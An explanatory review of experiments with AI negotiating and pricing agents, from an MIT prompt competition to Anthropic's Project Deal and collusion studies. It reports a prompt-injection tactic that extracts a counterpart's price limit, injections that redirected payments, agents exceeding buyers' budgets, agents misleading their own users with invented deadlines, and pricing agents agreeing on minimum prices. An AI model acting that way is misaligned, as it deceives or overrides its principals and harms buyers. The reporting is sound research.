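In February 2025, researchers at MIT and Johns Hopkins University ran a negotiation competition in which entrants wrote instructions in ordinary language, rather than programs as in the ANAC tournament. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of 180,098 negotiations. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, acted for both sides every time, so the agents differed only in their instructions.

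### How the competition worked

The 278 entrants came from more than 40 countries, and nearly a third reported considerable or extensive negotiating experience. In a preliminary round, 254 agents negotiated over a used table. Entrants saw their results and could revise their instructions. In the final round, 197 agents negotiated over a used chair, a rental contract and an employment contract. Every agent met every other agent twice in each scenario, once on each side, for a total of 38,612 negotiations per scenario.

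The seller could return the chair to a shop for $40, and the buyer could get a similar one from a shop for $120. Any price in between left both better off, so a deal gave them $80 to divide. Each contract covered several issues that mattered more to one side than to the other, and the agents could trade concessions. Each side could earn up to 3,500 points from a contract and got 500 if the talks failed.

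The organisers scored agents on how much they gained for themselves, how much the two sides gained together, how few messages they needed, and what impression they left on the counterpart. A language model supplied the impression scores by answering a questionnaire written for people. The researchers also had a model predict 228 ratings that people had given after real negotiations. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.58 with the actual ratings, so they accounted for only about a third of the variation.

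Many negotiations failed even though both sides could have gained from a deal. Agents agreed in 75% of the table sales, 68% of the chair sales, 69% of the employment negotiations and 63% of the rental negotiations.

### What warmth and dominance did

Another model, GPT-4.5, rated each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and for dominance (firmness in pursuing one's own interests). "Therapist 2.0" scored high on both, with 95 for warmth and 85 for dominance, because its author told it to build rapport above all but also to open with an extreme offer and use anything the counterpart let slip. "The Art of the Deal", which its author told to lie and manipulate, scored 0 for warmth and 100 for dominance.

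Warm agents did better overall, but they got slightly worse terms in the deals they closed. The table shows the average difference that goes with 50 more points of warmth, calculated from the study's regressions:

| Outcome | All negotiations | Closed deals only |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's gain, table sale | +$6 | −$6 |
| Agent's gain, chair sale | +$3 | −$1 (not significant) |
| Agent's points, employment | +112 | −33 |
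| Agent's points, rental | +226 | −90 |
| Both sides' points, employment | +338 | +3 (not significant) |
| Both sides' points, rental | +522 | −7 (not significant) |

The warm agents in the last two rows created more value because they reached a deal more often, not because they were better at finding trades that help both sides. Almost every closed employment deal was worth about 4,300 points to the two sides together, whatever the agents' manner, while a failed negotiation was worth 1,000. The extra points correspond to about 10 more deals in every 100 employment negotiations and about 12 more in every 100 rental negotiations.

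Dominance had smaller effects. Agents that scored 50 points higher on dominance gained about $3 more in the chair sale, or $4 more counting only closed deals, and 28 more points in closed employment contracts. Dominance made no clear difference to the agent's own gain in the other two scenarios, and it slightly reduced the joint value of closed contracts.

Vaccaro and colleagues conclude that dominant agents claim more but lose part of the benefit because their talks break down more often. The evidence for more frequent breakdowns is thin. In the main analysis, dominance had no statistically significant effect on the deal rate in any of the four scenarios. In a further analysis that also accounted for the counterpart's manner, the effect was significant only in the table sale.

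Agents' warmth and dominance together explain at most 1% of the variation in their gains across negotiations. A company that negotiates thousands of contracts might still notice the effect, but nobody could use an agent's manner to predict the outcome of a single deal.

The study also can't establish that warmth caused the better results, because the entrants chose how warm to make their agents. Those who wrote friendly instructions may have written better ones in other respects. An agent called "Loser" scored zero on both scales, and its instructions were five words telling it to be the worst negotiator possible.

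The published conversations suggest that the model itself was a poor bargainer. As a seller, "The Art of the Deal" twice told a buyer that the shop would pay only $40 for the chair, while insisting on $140. The buyer's agent didn't use this information. It offered $120, then ended the negotiation without a deal.

"Therapist 2.0" sold the chair for $126 with a small cushion, although the buyer had already mentioned a similar chair in a shop for $120. The seller's agent did well partly because the buyer's agent accepted a deal that was worse than no deal, unless the cushion was worth $6. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026), a press release marking the study's publication in *PNAS*, nevertheless presents Therapist 2.0 as proof that warmth and dominance work well together.

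### Tactics that would not work on people

The overall winner, NegoMate, succeeded because it prepared. Before making an offer, it had to write out its role, its priorities, its walk-away point and what the other side probably wanted, in a marked section hidden from the counterpart. It came first in points earned, second in the impression it left and third in joint value. Good human negotiators prepare the same way, but they can't do this before each of several hundred deals.

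Even NegoMate made elementary mistakes. In one chair sale, it announced that it was accepting a $100 offer when the buyer's latest offer was $90, and then asked for $110. Many newer models reason before answering without being told to, so NegoMate's method would probably give a smaller advantage today.

Another agent, "Inject+Voss", used prompt injection (instructions planted in a message) to come second in value claimed. It asked its counterpart to list its first offer, its second offer and its "best and final offer", and said it would not see the answers. One buyer's agent replied with $100, $110 and $120. The seller's agent accepted $120, the price at the shop, and so took the whole $80.

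Language models are vulnerable to this because they receive their principal's instructions and the counterpart's messages as one sequence of text. Developers mark who wrote each part and train models to give the principal priority, but this training can fail. Walsh adds in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that developers build these models to follow instructions, whereas a person would probably see that the request was improper.

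A negotiating agent has to read messages from a counterpart that can gain by misleading it, whereas an agent that summarises web pages can keep to trusted sites. Hand-written ANAC agents did not have this weakness, because they treated a message only as an offer, an acceptance or a withdrawal. A market could restore some of that protection by limiting agents to offers in a fixed form, but they would then lose the explanations and questions that make ordinary language useful.

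A principal can also withhold the secret limit from the negotiating model. If a separate program holds the $120 limit and only approves or rejects proposed deals, the model can't reveal the figure. But the model would have to bargain without information about how much room it had, and a patient counterpart could still infer the limit from the deals the program rejected.

Inject+Voss ranked in the bottom 12% for the impression it left. Vaccaro and colleagues take this as a sign that exploitation damages relationships, as it does between people. A simpler possible explanation is that Inject+Voss often failed to reach a deal. Raters gave nearly every closed deal a score of about 5.7, so low averages came mostly from failed talks. Inject+Voss must have had many of these, because it was instructed to accept an ordinary offer only after the counterpart had repeated it five times.

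### Assigning personalities in an experiment

To find out whether warmth itself improves results, researchers would have to assign it to agents at random. Vaccaro and Curhan (2026) propose a method for doing this in *Personality Engineering with AI Agents*, first released in May 2026, but report no new experiment. Jared Curhan, an MIT professor who studies negotiation, also worked on the competition.

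A researcher would give each agent target levels of warmth and dominance, such as 50 out of 100 for each, keep everything else about the agents the same, and check from questionnaires and transcripts that they behaved accordingly. Vaccaro and Curhan point out that people are hard to study this way. Two people told to be "somewhat warm" will interpret the instruction differently, and both may turn cold when the other side is rude. Few people can stay very warm and very firm at once, although many textbooks recommend it.

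The method could settle some old disagreements about warmth in negotiation. Vaccaro and Curhan cite one experiment in which warm messages led to worse prices, and another in which showing positive emotion closed more deals and won concessions. In the competition, warm agents closed more deals but got less from each, which suggests that the two findings could both be partly right. By assigning personalities to agents, researchers could also test whether an agent should start warm and become firm later, and which manner works best against a hostile counterpart.

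The scale is a weak point. Raising an agent's warmth from 60 to 70 may change its behaviour more, or less, than raising it from 70 to 80, and another model may express the same setting differently. Vaccaro and Curhan therefore want researchers to repeat each experiment with several models, which the competition did not do. They also warn that a warm agent may not have anything like a warm person's psychology. Researchers would have to compare a result with smaller human experiments before applying it to people.

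### A market with many buyers and sellers

*Magentic Marketplace* (2025), by a team at Microsoft, describes a simulated market in which agents choose whom to deal with, which they never had to do in the competition. Customers' agents search for businesses, ask questions, compare offers and pay. Businesses' agents answer the questions and make the offers. The researchers invented the customers and businesses, including restaurants and home-repair contractors, so they knew exactly what each customer wanted and which business could best supply it.

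The main measure was customer welfare, the value to customers of what they bought minus what they paid. A customer who wants a particular meal and a table outdoors gains nothing from a cheap meal at a restaurant that has no outdoor tables. The models included OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, and smaller open models. The best models came close to the highest possible welfare only when the search tool returned the right businesses, and they did worse with more realistic search.

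Every model strongly favoured the first offer it received. Replying first helped a business 10 to 30 times as much as making a better offer, so businesses in such a market would have more reason to speed up their replies than to improve what they sell. The market's operator could remove the advantage of replying first by holding all offers until a fixed time and releasing them together, much as in a sealed-bid auction, but the agents might then favour whichever offer was listed first.

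More choice made customers worse off, although in theory a buyer who is free to ignore extra options can't be harmed by them. When the number of search results rose from 3 to 100, welfare fell from about 2,000 to 1,400 with GPT-5, from 1,700 to 1,350 with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and from 1,800 to 600 with Claude Sonnet 4. Claude Sonnet 4 often contacted businesses that didn't sell what the customer wanted, and most of the models contacted only a few businesses however many the search returned.

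The researchers also had some businesses try to manipulate the customers' agents. Some methods were familiar from advertising, such as invented awards, false claims of popularity and warnings about food poisoning at a competitor's restaurant. Others were prompt injections.

| Customers' model | Effect of manipulation |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | None of the methods changed its choices |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Resisted all but the strongest prompt injections |
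| GPT-4o | Prompt injection sent all payments to the manipulator |
| gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-4b (open models) | Prompt injection did the same, and false awards and popularity claims also won business |

Claude Sonnet 4 resisted manipulation best but coped worst with a long list of options, so buyers need more than one kind of test to choose a model. The researchers also tested only the attacks they thought of, and an attacker who can send the same agent thousands of messages has many chances to find one that works. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results don't show how the leading models of late 2026 would do. Microsoft published the software, so anyone can repeat the experiment with newer models.

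### Agents that overspend

*The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) tested negotiations over real consumer products in which one language model bargained for the buyer and another for the seller. The models came from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba, and ranged from the older GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1.

The agents sometimes exceeded their principals' limits. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* gives the example of a buyer who wanted to spend $500 on an iPhone that normally cost $1,000, and whose agent bought it for $900. A test that measured only discounts would record a 10% saving, even though the price was 80% over the buyer's budget. Other agents stayed within a generous budget but paid more than the list price, or settled early when they could have paid less.

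Buyers with a weaker agent than the seller's also paid about 2% more than buyers whose agent matched it. That is $20 on the iPhone but $600 on a $30,000 car, and a seller that uses a better model than its customers would collect the difference on every sale. In remarks reported in Chinese by 凤凰网 in *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), Vaccaro says that a good agent can give professional bargaining skill to people who could never afford a negotiator, but that if the best agents go mainly to the richest users, they will widen existing inequalities.

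Overspending is easier to prevent than weak bargaining. A few lines of ordinary code can block any payment above $500, just as the fish market's handset blocked a bid without credit. But this check won't catch a bad deal within the budget. To stop the buyer's agent from paying $126 for the chair, the program would also need information about the $120 chair in the shop.

The study predates the models of 2026, and stronger models seem to make fewer of these mistakes. In Liang and Xu's supply-contract experiment, the flagship models almost never closed a deal that lost one side money. Those agents had exact payoff formulas, though, which are much more precise than a shopper's "about $500".

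### How far human negotiation theory applies

Curhan, quoted by MIT Sloan, concludes from the competition that to succeed against an AI agent, "you may still need to act like a human." The results for GPT-4o-mini give this some support. Courtesy was associated with more deals, firmness sometimes with a larger share, and careful preparation with both, consistent with textbook advice for human negotiators. A model trained on human writing could be expected to respond to politeness roughly as people do.

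According to Walsh, Curhan adds that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives, because that side will keep negotiating however badly the other treats it. The competition couldn't test this, since each scenario fixed the alternatives. *LLM Rationalis?*, by Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, suggests that language models respond weakly to differences in power. It compared people with four models and found that people adjusted their offers to the situation, while the models tended to start from extreme positions and adjust little to which side had more bargaining power.

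Negotiators can also get similar results by different methods. *PieArena* (2026) found that leading models negotiated about as well as MBA students. The models differed in how often they deceived, how accurately they calculated and how well they followed instructions, but none of these differences showed up in the deals. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026), 216 people and several leading models gained similar amounts from trading, but the models traded more conservatively. Statistical programs written for the task made aggressive proposals that the other traders often rejected, yet they earned more than the people or the language models.

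Studies have found that people who negotiate for others bargain differently when the person they represent is present. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent test with newer models, looked for the same effect in 11,200 negotiations with eight models: GPT-5.6 Luna and Terra, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 5, three Qwen models and DeepSeek V4 Flash. In some negotiations the agent had only a written description of its user's preferences. In others it could consult the user, played by another model, and needed the user's consent to close a deal.

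On average, agents with an active user opened more aggressively and earned 13.7% more. The gain was 35.8% in a simple sale but close to zero in two games where the sides had to find trades across several issues. Claude Sonnet 5 hardly gained at all. The gain fell to 7% when the user took part only at the start, and disappeared when the user sent only neutral stock replies, so the extra money came from what users told their agents.

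With a user present, agents were about twice as likely to mislead or otherwise mistreat the counterpart, for instance by threatening to turn to other buyers who did not exist. In 14.3% of games they also misled or pressured their own user. One agent told its user that it would close the deal in two minutes unless the user objected, although the game had no time limit. This misconduct occurred even with users who sent only stock replies, and it was unrelated to how much the agents earned.

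Human negotiators usually bluff in the hope of gaining something, and theories of human bargaining largely explain deception this way. These theories don't account for agents that mislead both sides for no benefit.

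## Agents trading employees' belongings: Project Deal and Project Swap

Unlike those experiments, Project Deal let people take goods home. Anthropic ran the market for its staff in December 2025, and it ended with a party where people exchanged the things their agents had traded, including a snowboard and a bag of ping-pong balls.

The 69 participants worked in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Each had $100 to spend, which Anthropic paid afterwards as a gift card, plus what the person's agent had earned and minus what it had spent. Claude, Anthropic's language model, interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about goods, prices and how their agent should behave, and Anthropic based the agent's instructions on the answers. The agents then traded in Slack, an office messaging service, without anyone approving the deals. Anthropic does not recommend trading without approval outside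 an experiment.

The agents had to find one another as well as bargain. They listed more than 500 items and closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, or about $22 each, so most of the items probably went unsold.

Some of the bargaining was mild. The buyer of the folding bicycle had told Claude to talk like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, and the agent announced in character, in its first post, that it had up to $100 to spend on a bicycle. The seller's agent opened at only $75. The designer of an ANAC agent would have hidden the $100 limit, and a tougher seller would have used it to ask for more.

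### Four markets with the same people and goods

Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel, with the same participants, belongings and interviews. In two, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model at the time. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. Only one of the four markets led to real exchanges, and every agent in it ran on Opus, so nobody lost money by having the weaker agent. Participants learned which market was real only after they answered a survey about the results of all four.

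The random assignment makes the comparison between models trustworthy. If people had picked their own model, those who picked Opus might also have owned better things. Because many participants had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, Anthropic could also compare each of these people's results under the two models.

| Measure | Difference with Opus | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
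| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Price of the same item, Opus selling | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price of the same item, Opus buying | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two models were equally good. At the usual threshold of 0.05, only the difference in the chance of a sale is not statistically significant. Two more deals per person is a lot, since the average participant took part in about 5.4 purchases and sales in the real market.

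Opus was worth an average of $2.68 to a seller, or about 13% of the average price of $20.05, and about 12% of that price to a buyer. The seller's gain is more than a fifth of the median price of $12, but an average effect is better compared with the average price, which a few expensive items raised.

Opus sold the bicycle for $65 and Haiku sold it for $38, a gap ten times the average. The sale of a lab-grown ruby shows how such a gap can arise. Opus asked $60, and several interested buyers bid the price up to $65. Haiku asked $40 and let a buyer talk it down to $35, so most of the $30 gap came from its lower asking price.

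When Opus sold to Haiku, the average price was $24.18, compared with $18.63 when Opus sold to Opus. That $5.55 difference overstates the effect of the buyer's model, because the two groups of sales included different items. For the same item, the buyer's model made a difference of $2.45.

Even the comparisons of the same item include only completed sales. Anthropic notes that Opus may have been better at picking promising deals, in which case the figures exaggerate its skill at haggling. The seller benefits either way, but a company that wanted only a better haggler could gain less than it expected.

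### A disadvantage that people did not notice

In the survey, participants rated the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals made by Opus averaged 4.05 and deals made by Haiku 4.06, both almost exactly at the midpoint of 4.

Haiku's users sold too cheaply and also paid too much. If one end of the fairness scale meant "unfair to the seller" and the other "unfair to the buyer", their complaints about sales and purchases could cancel out, leaving an average near 4. Satisfaction ratings do not have this problem, and they barely differed either. People with Opus rated their deals 0.22 points higher on a seven-point scale, a difference that chance could easily produce.

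Anthropic also asked people to treat everything they had bought and sold in each market as a bundle, and to rank the bundles. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus bundle and 11 their Haiku bundle. With so few people, at least 20 would have had to prefer Opus for the result to be statistically significant, so the survey could have missed a moderate preference. Rankings also depend on how much people like the particular things in a bundle, as well as on the prices.

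Still, the participants saw the results of all four markets side by side, which no ordinary customer could do. Someone selling a house can look up what similar houses sold for, but the owner of a ten-year-old folding bicycle with a faulty latch has few similar sales to check and may think $38 is a reasonable price.

In the same survey, 46% said they would pay for an agent like this one. Customers who cannot tell a good agent from a poor one have little reason to pay more for the good one, so providers have less reason to improve their agents. Anthropic suggests that inequality could develop unnoticed in this way.

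### What an agent learns in a short interview

One participant's agent bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. The agent had inferred his taste very accurately from a short conversation, but it did not know what he owned. Better bargaining could have lowered the price, but he would still have had no use for a second snowboard.

Agents sometimes filled gaps in their knowledge by inventing things. One employee offered a free day with her dog. While arranging the visit, a colleague's agent apologised for replying late, saying it had been busy moving into a new place. Anthropic thinks Claude was playing the part of a person chatting online. Nobody was harmed, and the two people did spend the day together with the dog, but an agent that invented a detail about a bicycle's condition could cause its principal more trouble.

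The second experiment measured how much an agent learns about its principal. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees in six offices each brought in a book to give away and chatted with Claude for about five minutes about their reading tastes. Their agents then pitched and haggled on an open trading floor so that everyone could take home a book. Participants also ranked ten books by how much each interested them, so Anthropic could score the agents against these rankings.

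For each of the 45 possible pairs of the ten books, Anthropic checked whether the agent and the person it represented ranked the same book higher. On average, they agreed on 61% of pairs, or about 27 of the 45, whereas guessing would match on 22 or 23. The 2026 ANAC tournament used a similar score to measure how well agents modelled their counterparts, but it gave each agent its own principal's full preferences. In a market for real people, the principal's own preferences are also hard to find out.

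Anthropic calls 61% surprisingly good for such a short chat, and it probably is. It is a weak basis for trading, however. Suppose two agents agree to swap books because each expects its own reader to prefer the other book, and each is right 61% of the time. If their errors are unrelated, the swaps turn out like this:

| How often each agent is right | Both readers gain | One gains, one loses | Both lose |
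|---|---|---|---|
| 61% | 37% | 48% | 15% |
| 75% | 56% | 38% | 6% |
| 90% | 81% | 18% | 1% |

Real agents should do somewhat better than the first row, because they can hold out for swaps where the preference seems clear. But better negotiating cannot make up for not knowing which book the reader wants. Anthropic found the same in its market, where the agents traded well and the results fell short mostly because the agents lacked information about their participants.

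A longer interview would help, though it would take more of people's time. Access to a person's past purchases would also help, but with some loss of privacy. The choice of questions matters too. Pactum's chatbot asks suppliers to choose between alternatives, and an agent could do the same with the person it represents, starting with the pairs of books it is least sure about. It could ask again during the negotiation, when it knows which books are on offer.

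### Does the model matter more than the instructions?

Project Deal's participants gave their agents very different instructions. One wanted colleagues to think of him as nice and "not a haggler", while another told his agent to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Claude read the interviews and sorted participants by whether they had asked for aggressive bargaining.

Anthropic found no clear benefit from negotiating aggressively. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but in the interviews they had also named asking prices about $26 higher on average. After Anthropic accounted for those asking prices, the difference fell to about $1, which could be due to chance. Aggressive buyers paid 56 cents more than others, which could also be due to chance.

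For a more direct comparison, Anthropic re-ran every trading floor in Project Swap dozens of times with different models and instructions. It reports that the model affected an agent's negotiating results more than the instructions did.

Imas, Lee and Misra (2025), in *Agentic Interactions*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They asked people to write instructions for agents that bargained over a 2020 Toyota Camry with 45,000 miles on it. The seller could trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, so a deal created a gain of $4,000 to divide. Participants saw examples of good and bad instructions, wrote their own for both roles, and could test them in simulation as often as they liked. Their agents then negotiated with other participants' agents. Each participant's bonus was a thousandth of their average gain across the two roles, or $2 if their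 agents always split the $4,000 evenly.

Everyone had the same goal and the same figures, so differences in what people wanted could not affect the results. Even so, 73% of the variation depended on who had written the instructions, according to *Agentic Interactions* (Bronevetsky, 2026), a set of notes on a talk by Alex Imas. If the agents had merely carried out the goal, all the variation would have come from the randomness of the language model. Measured characteristics, such as demographics and negotiating experience, explained about 17% of the variation, and the wording of the instructions explained 63%. These figures overlap because a person's characteristics affect what they write.

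The agents had no information about the people who wrote their instructions, yet their results differed with the writer's gender and personality. The gender gap was the reverse of the one among people who negotiated over the same car themselves. The agents' results varied at least as much as those of the people, who most often settled on an even split. Imas and colleagues call the ability to instruct an agent well "machine fluency". They also tried better models, which made "not much of a difference".

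Anthropic acknowledges some tension between Project Deal and these findings. Much of it may come from the way the experiments worked.

Project Deal tested only whether instructions to be aggressive made a difference. Other instructions can still matter a great deal. In the MIT competition, warmth and dominance made little difference to an agent's gains, but the winning agent benefited from instructions that made it prepare.

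Anthropic also accounted for asking prices, which explained most of the aggressive sellers' extra $6. An asking price is itself an instruction, and "ask for $80" is probably more useful to an agent than "be tough." These instructions may have raised the sale prices, or some of the aggressive sellers may have owned better things. Project Deal cannot separate the two explanations because participants chose their own asking prices. In the Camry task every car was identical, so a high opening price could only reflect strategy.

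Participants also gave their instructions differently. Imas and colleagues had them write a "strategic playbook", and a vague or contradictory one could ruin the negotiation. Anthropic's participants only had to answer Claude's questions, so their agents' instructions had a similar structure and depended less on writing skill. These participants also worked for an AI company, so they were probably better than most people at telling a model what they wanted.

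A test can miss the effect of the models if both sides switch models together. In Project Deal, giving the seller Opus raised the price by $2.68, and giving the buyer Opus lowered it by $2.45. Giving Opus to both would therefore have raised the average price by only 23 cents, and a researcher who compared an all-Haiku market with an all-Opus one might conclude that the model did not matter. The measured effect also depends on which models are compared, and Anthropic compared its best with its smallest.

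Whether the model or the instructions matter more depends on how much each varies. In an experiment with enough deliberately bad instructions, like those of "Loser" in the MIT competition, the instructions would decide nearly everything. Anthropic chose the alternatives in Project Swap's re-runs, while the Camry study used whatever instructions its participants wrote. To compare the two effects fairly, researchers could take ordinary people's instructions, run each set on several models, and have all the resulting agents negotiate with the same counterparts.

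On current evidence, telling a competent agent to be tough or friendly probably makes little difference, and choosing a stronger model helps if the other side has a weaker one. A user's prices, priorities and alternatives still matter, and an agent that has to guess them will often guess wrong.

### A market among colleagues

*Anthropic's AI agent-to-agent marketplace experiment*, an article on a legal technology site, points out that Project Deal was a small trial with volunteers who were comfortable with technology and had no reason to cheat one another. They traded things they wanted to get rid of, used money from their employer, and would see the colleagues they had traded with at work the next day. Project Swap had much the same limits, since its participants were also Anthropic employees and risked only ending up with a dull book.

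The same employees could be less gentle with an agent when they dealt with it themselves. In an earlier experiment, Project Vend, Anthropic let Claude run a small shop in the office, and staff goaded it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. That was an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, but an agent in an open market would meet counterparts who stand to make real money by manipulating it, and neither trading experiment tested that.

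Every agent in both experiments ran on a version of Claude, which may have made the bargaining friendlier. One agent bought ping-pong balls for $3 after its principal told it to spend up to $5 on a gift for itself. When it explained this, the seller's agent replied that selling to "a fellow Claude" felt "cosmically correct". Little money was at stake, but someone selling a valuable item would not want their agent to be partial to the buyer.

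Differences between one company's models are also weak evidence of how much rival companies' models differ. But other tests suggest that the problem is general. Stanford HAI describes agents' negotiating skill as "wildly different" in its account of the simulated sales in which buyers with the weaker agent paid about 2% more.

### Would better agents narrow the gap between people?

People already bargain with unequal skill, since many dislike haggling or do it badly, while companies employ professionals. An agent that anyone can use could help the worst negotiators most, just as a calculator most helps people who are slow at arithmetic. A good interview would reduce the advantage of people who write good instructions. Bronevetsky also expects the differences between users to shrink as developers train models specifically to negotiate, because the agents will then respond more to what users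 want than to how they phrase it.

A user's own effort may also make up for a weaker model. When a user took part in the negotiation, Haiku 4.5, the weaker model in Project Deal, earned 19% more on average, the largest gain among the eight models that Pan and colleagues tested. The newer Claude Sonnet 5 earned only 1.7% more, which could be due to chance. The other models fit this pattern less clearly. The user was also played by another model, so a busy person might not get the same benefit.

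The case for a wider gap begins with the fact that some of the gains in Project Deal came at other people's expense. When a seller got a higher price, the buyer paid more, and the same may be partly true of the extra deals, which may have been taken from other people. The four markets produced 782 deals, 186 of them in the all-Opus market that counted, so the other three averaged about 199. Those totals give no sign that a market closes more deals when everyone has a strong agent, although four markets are too few to be sure. If the advantage is mostly relative, each person has a reason to buy a better agent than other people have, even though the price advantage largely disappears once everyone has one.

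Companies can justify paying for stronger agents more easily than households can, because they spread the cost over more deals. In Project Deal, a stronger agent earned sellers $2.68 more per item. If it cost $20 more a month, a person who sold two items a month would earn an extra $5.36, less than the added cost. A shop that sold 1,000 items a month would earn an extra $2,680. Its customers would pay that extra money, and going by the survey, few of them would notice.

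The Camry study adds a reason to doubt that agents alone will make bargaining results more equal. Its participants had the same task, the same figures and unlimited practice, yet their results varied at least as much as those of people who bargained in person. In a real market, people would also differ in how much money they could pay for a model and how much time they could spend on instructions.

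The outcome probably depends more on whether the two sides have similar agents than on how good agents become. Two neighbours using the same free agent would have little to fear from each other. A shopper using that agent is in a weaker position against a retailer that has paid for a better one and tested it on millions of sales. Improving both agents would not necessarily help the shopper.

Market rules could make the difference in skill matter less. In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind warn that an economy of AI agents could worsen inequality, and they consider auctions as a fairer way to allocate resources. In a second-price auction, for example, an agent does best by bidding exactly what the item is worth to its principal, so bargaining skill gives no advantage. But the agent may not know that value after a five-minute chat. An auction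 also needs several bidders, and an old folding bicycle might not attract as many as the ruby did.

Customers would also benefit from seeing how well their agent does. A marketplace could publish the average price each model gets for similar goods, or re-run a sample of negotiations with another model, as Anthropic did. The owner of the bicycle that sold for $38 could then learn that their agent usually gets less than others do, and switch before selling anything else.

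## Pricing agents that collude

The owner whose folding bicycle sold for $38 lost money in a deal their own agent made, but when the agents of competing sellers agree on a price, the losers are buyers who have no agent in the negotiation. Such a deal can be Pareto-efficient for the sellers and still harm buyers, and agents that are better at reaching agreement may do more of this harm.

Sellers collude when they keep prices above the level that competition would produce. Most experiments on pricing agents use the same simulated market, whose formulas Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, sets out. Suppose two sellers make slightly different versions of a product at a cost of $1 each, and 100 customers each buy one item or nothing. If the sellers charge p₁ and p₂, the number of customers who choose the first seller is:

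100 × e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / (e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1)

The 1 at the end represents the option of buying nothing. Three pairs of prices show the sellers' problem:

| A's price | B's price | A's profit | B's profit | Customers who buy nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.47 | $1.47 | $22.3 | $22.3 | 6 |
| $1.93 | $1.93 | $33.7 | $33.7 | 27 |
| $1.66 | $1.93 | $41.3 | $19.8 | 16 |

The competitive price is $1.47, because neither seller can gain by changing its price alone. At $1.93, the two sellers earn the largest possible joint profit, as they would if one company owned both. Together they earn about $23 more per round than at the competitive price, while customers lose about $39 through higher prices and forgone purchases.

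The last row shows why a seller might undercut. If B responds by charging $1.47 from then on, A gains $7.6 once and loses $11.4 in every later round. Undercutting pays only if A values a dollar of next round's profit at less than about 40 cents today. The threat of a price war can therefore keep prices high even if the sellers have made no promise to each other.

### From learning programs to language models

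In 2020 the economist Emilio Calvano and three co-authors put programs that use Q-learning, a trial-and-error method, into this market. Such a program keeps a score for each price it could charge after each pair of prices in the previous round. In a version that Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, modelled on Calvano's, the score changes after every round like this:

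new score = 0.85 × old score + 0.15 × (profit + 0.95 × best score available next round)

The pricing programs learned to charge more than the competitive price, even though they could not communicate and nobody told them to cooperate. When one cut its price, the other punished it with low prices for a while, and then both returned to the high price.

Many economists doubted that pricing programs would collude in practice, because the programs needed long, costly training and competitors could exploit them. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, avoided this training by using GPT-4. Each agent received its costs, up to 100 rounds of past prices and its own notes, and had to maximise long-run profit. The agents did not know the demand formula or that their competitor was a program. After 300 rounds, they were typically charging more than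 the competitive price.

The size of the increase depended on a few words in the instructions. One set prohibited actions that "undermine profitability", and another included the point that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. Prices were much higher with the first wording, and profits came close to the joint maximum. Agents with either wording answered "yes" in 20 out of 20 trials when asked whether undercutting increases sales, so the second wording added no new information. It probably led the agents to give this fact more weight.

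Fish and colleagues also tested whether trying to avoid a price war affected the agents' prices. They went back to earlier points in the experiment, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and reran the next round. Prices rose by about four cents on average. The effect is small, but it is better evidence than the agents' own explanations, which may not describe how they chose their prices.

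These results have partly held up with other models. In February 2026 the same team ran GPT-5.2 with the first wording and got an average price of $1.79. Garra repeated the comparison with DeepSeek-V3.1 and found a weaker effect: 76% of runs ended above the competitive price with the first wording and 29% with the second.

### Agents that can talk, and agents that cannot

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) describes pricing games with three to eight agents. The agents all paid the same wholesale price, and each sought to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately. In the first round, one agent wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate which agent would serve which part of the market. By the third round, the agents had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

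Anthropic then removed every direct channel. The agents still matched one another's prices to the penny, using a public board that listed them.

The agreed minimum prices are stronger evidence of collusion than the silent matching, because sellers with the same costs and similar products would also charge the same price under full competition, though a lower one. Anthropic does not report the price levels, the number of runs or which models played this game, so readers cannot tell how much the silent matching would have cost buyers.

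Anthropic attributes this to the fact that copies of a model tend to act alike. In another of its experiments, 18 of 30 agents chose the same name for a branch of a software project. But acting alike can hurt the agents. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other but both do better by cooperating, the agents all betrayed one another at the same time and lowered their own rewards.

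Other tests that let agents chat had similar results. *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents* reports that every model tested used messages to agree on minimum prices in simulated auctions with three buyers and three sellers. In *Sticky Collusion* (2026), five sellers running GPT-6-Luna could chat while a simulated chief executive pressed them for higher margins. The sellers ended up asking identical prices in all five sessions.

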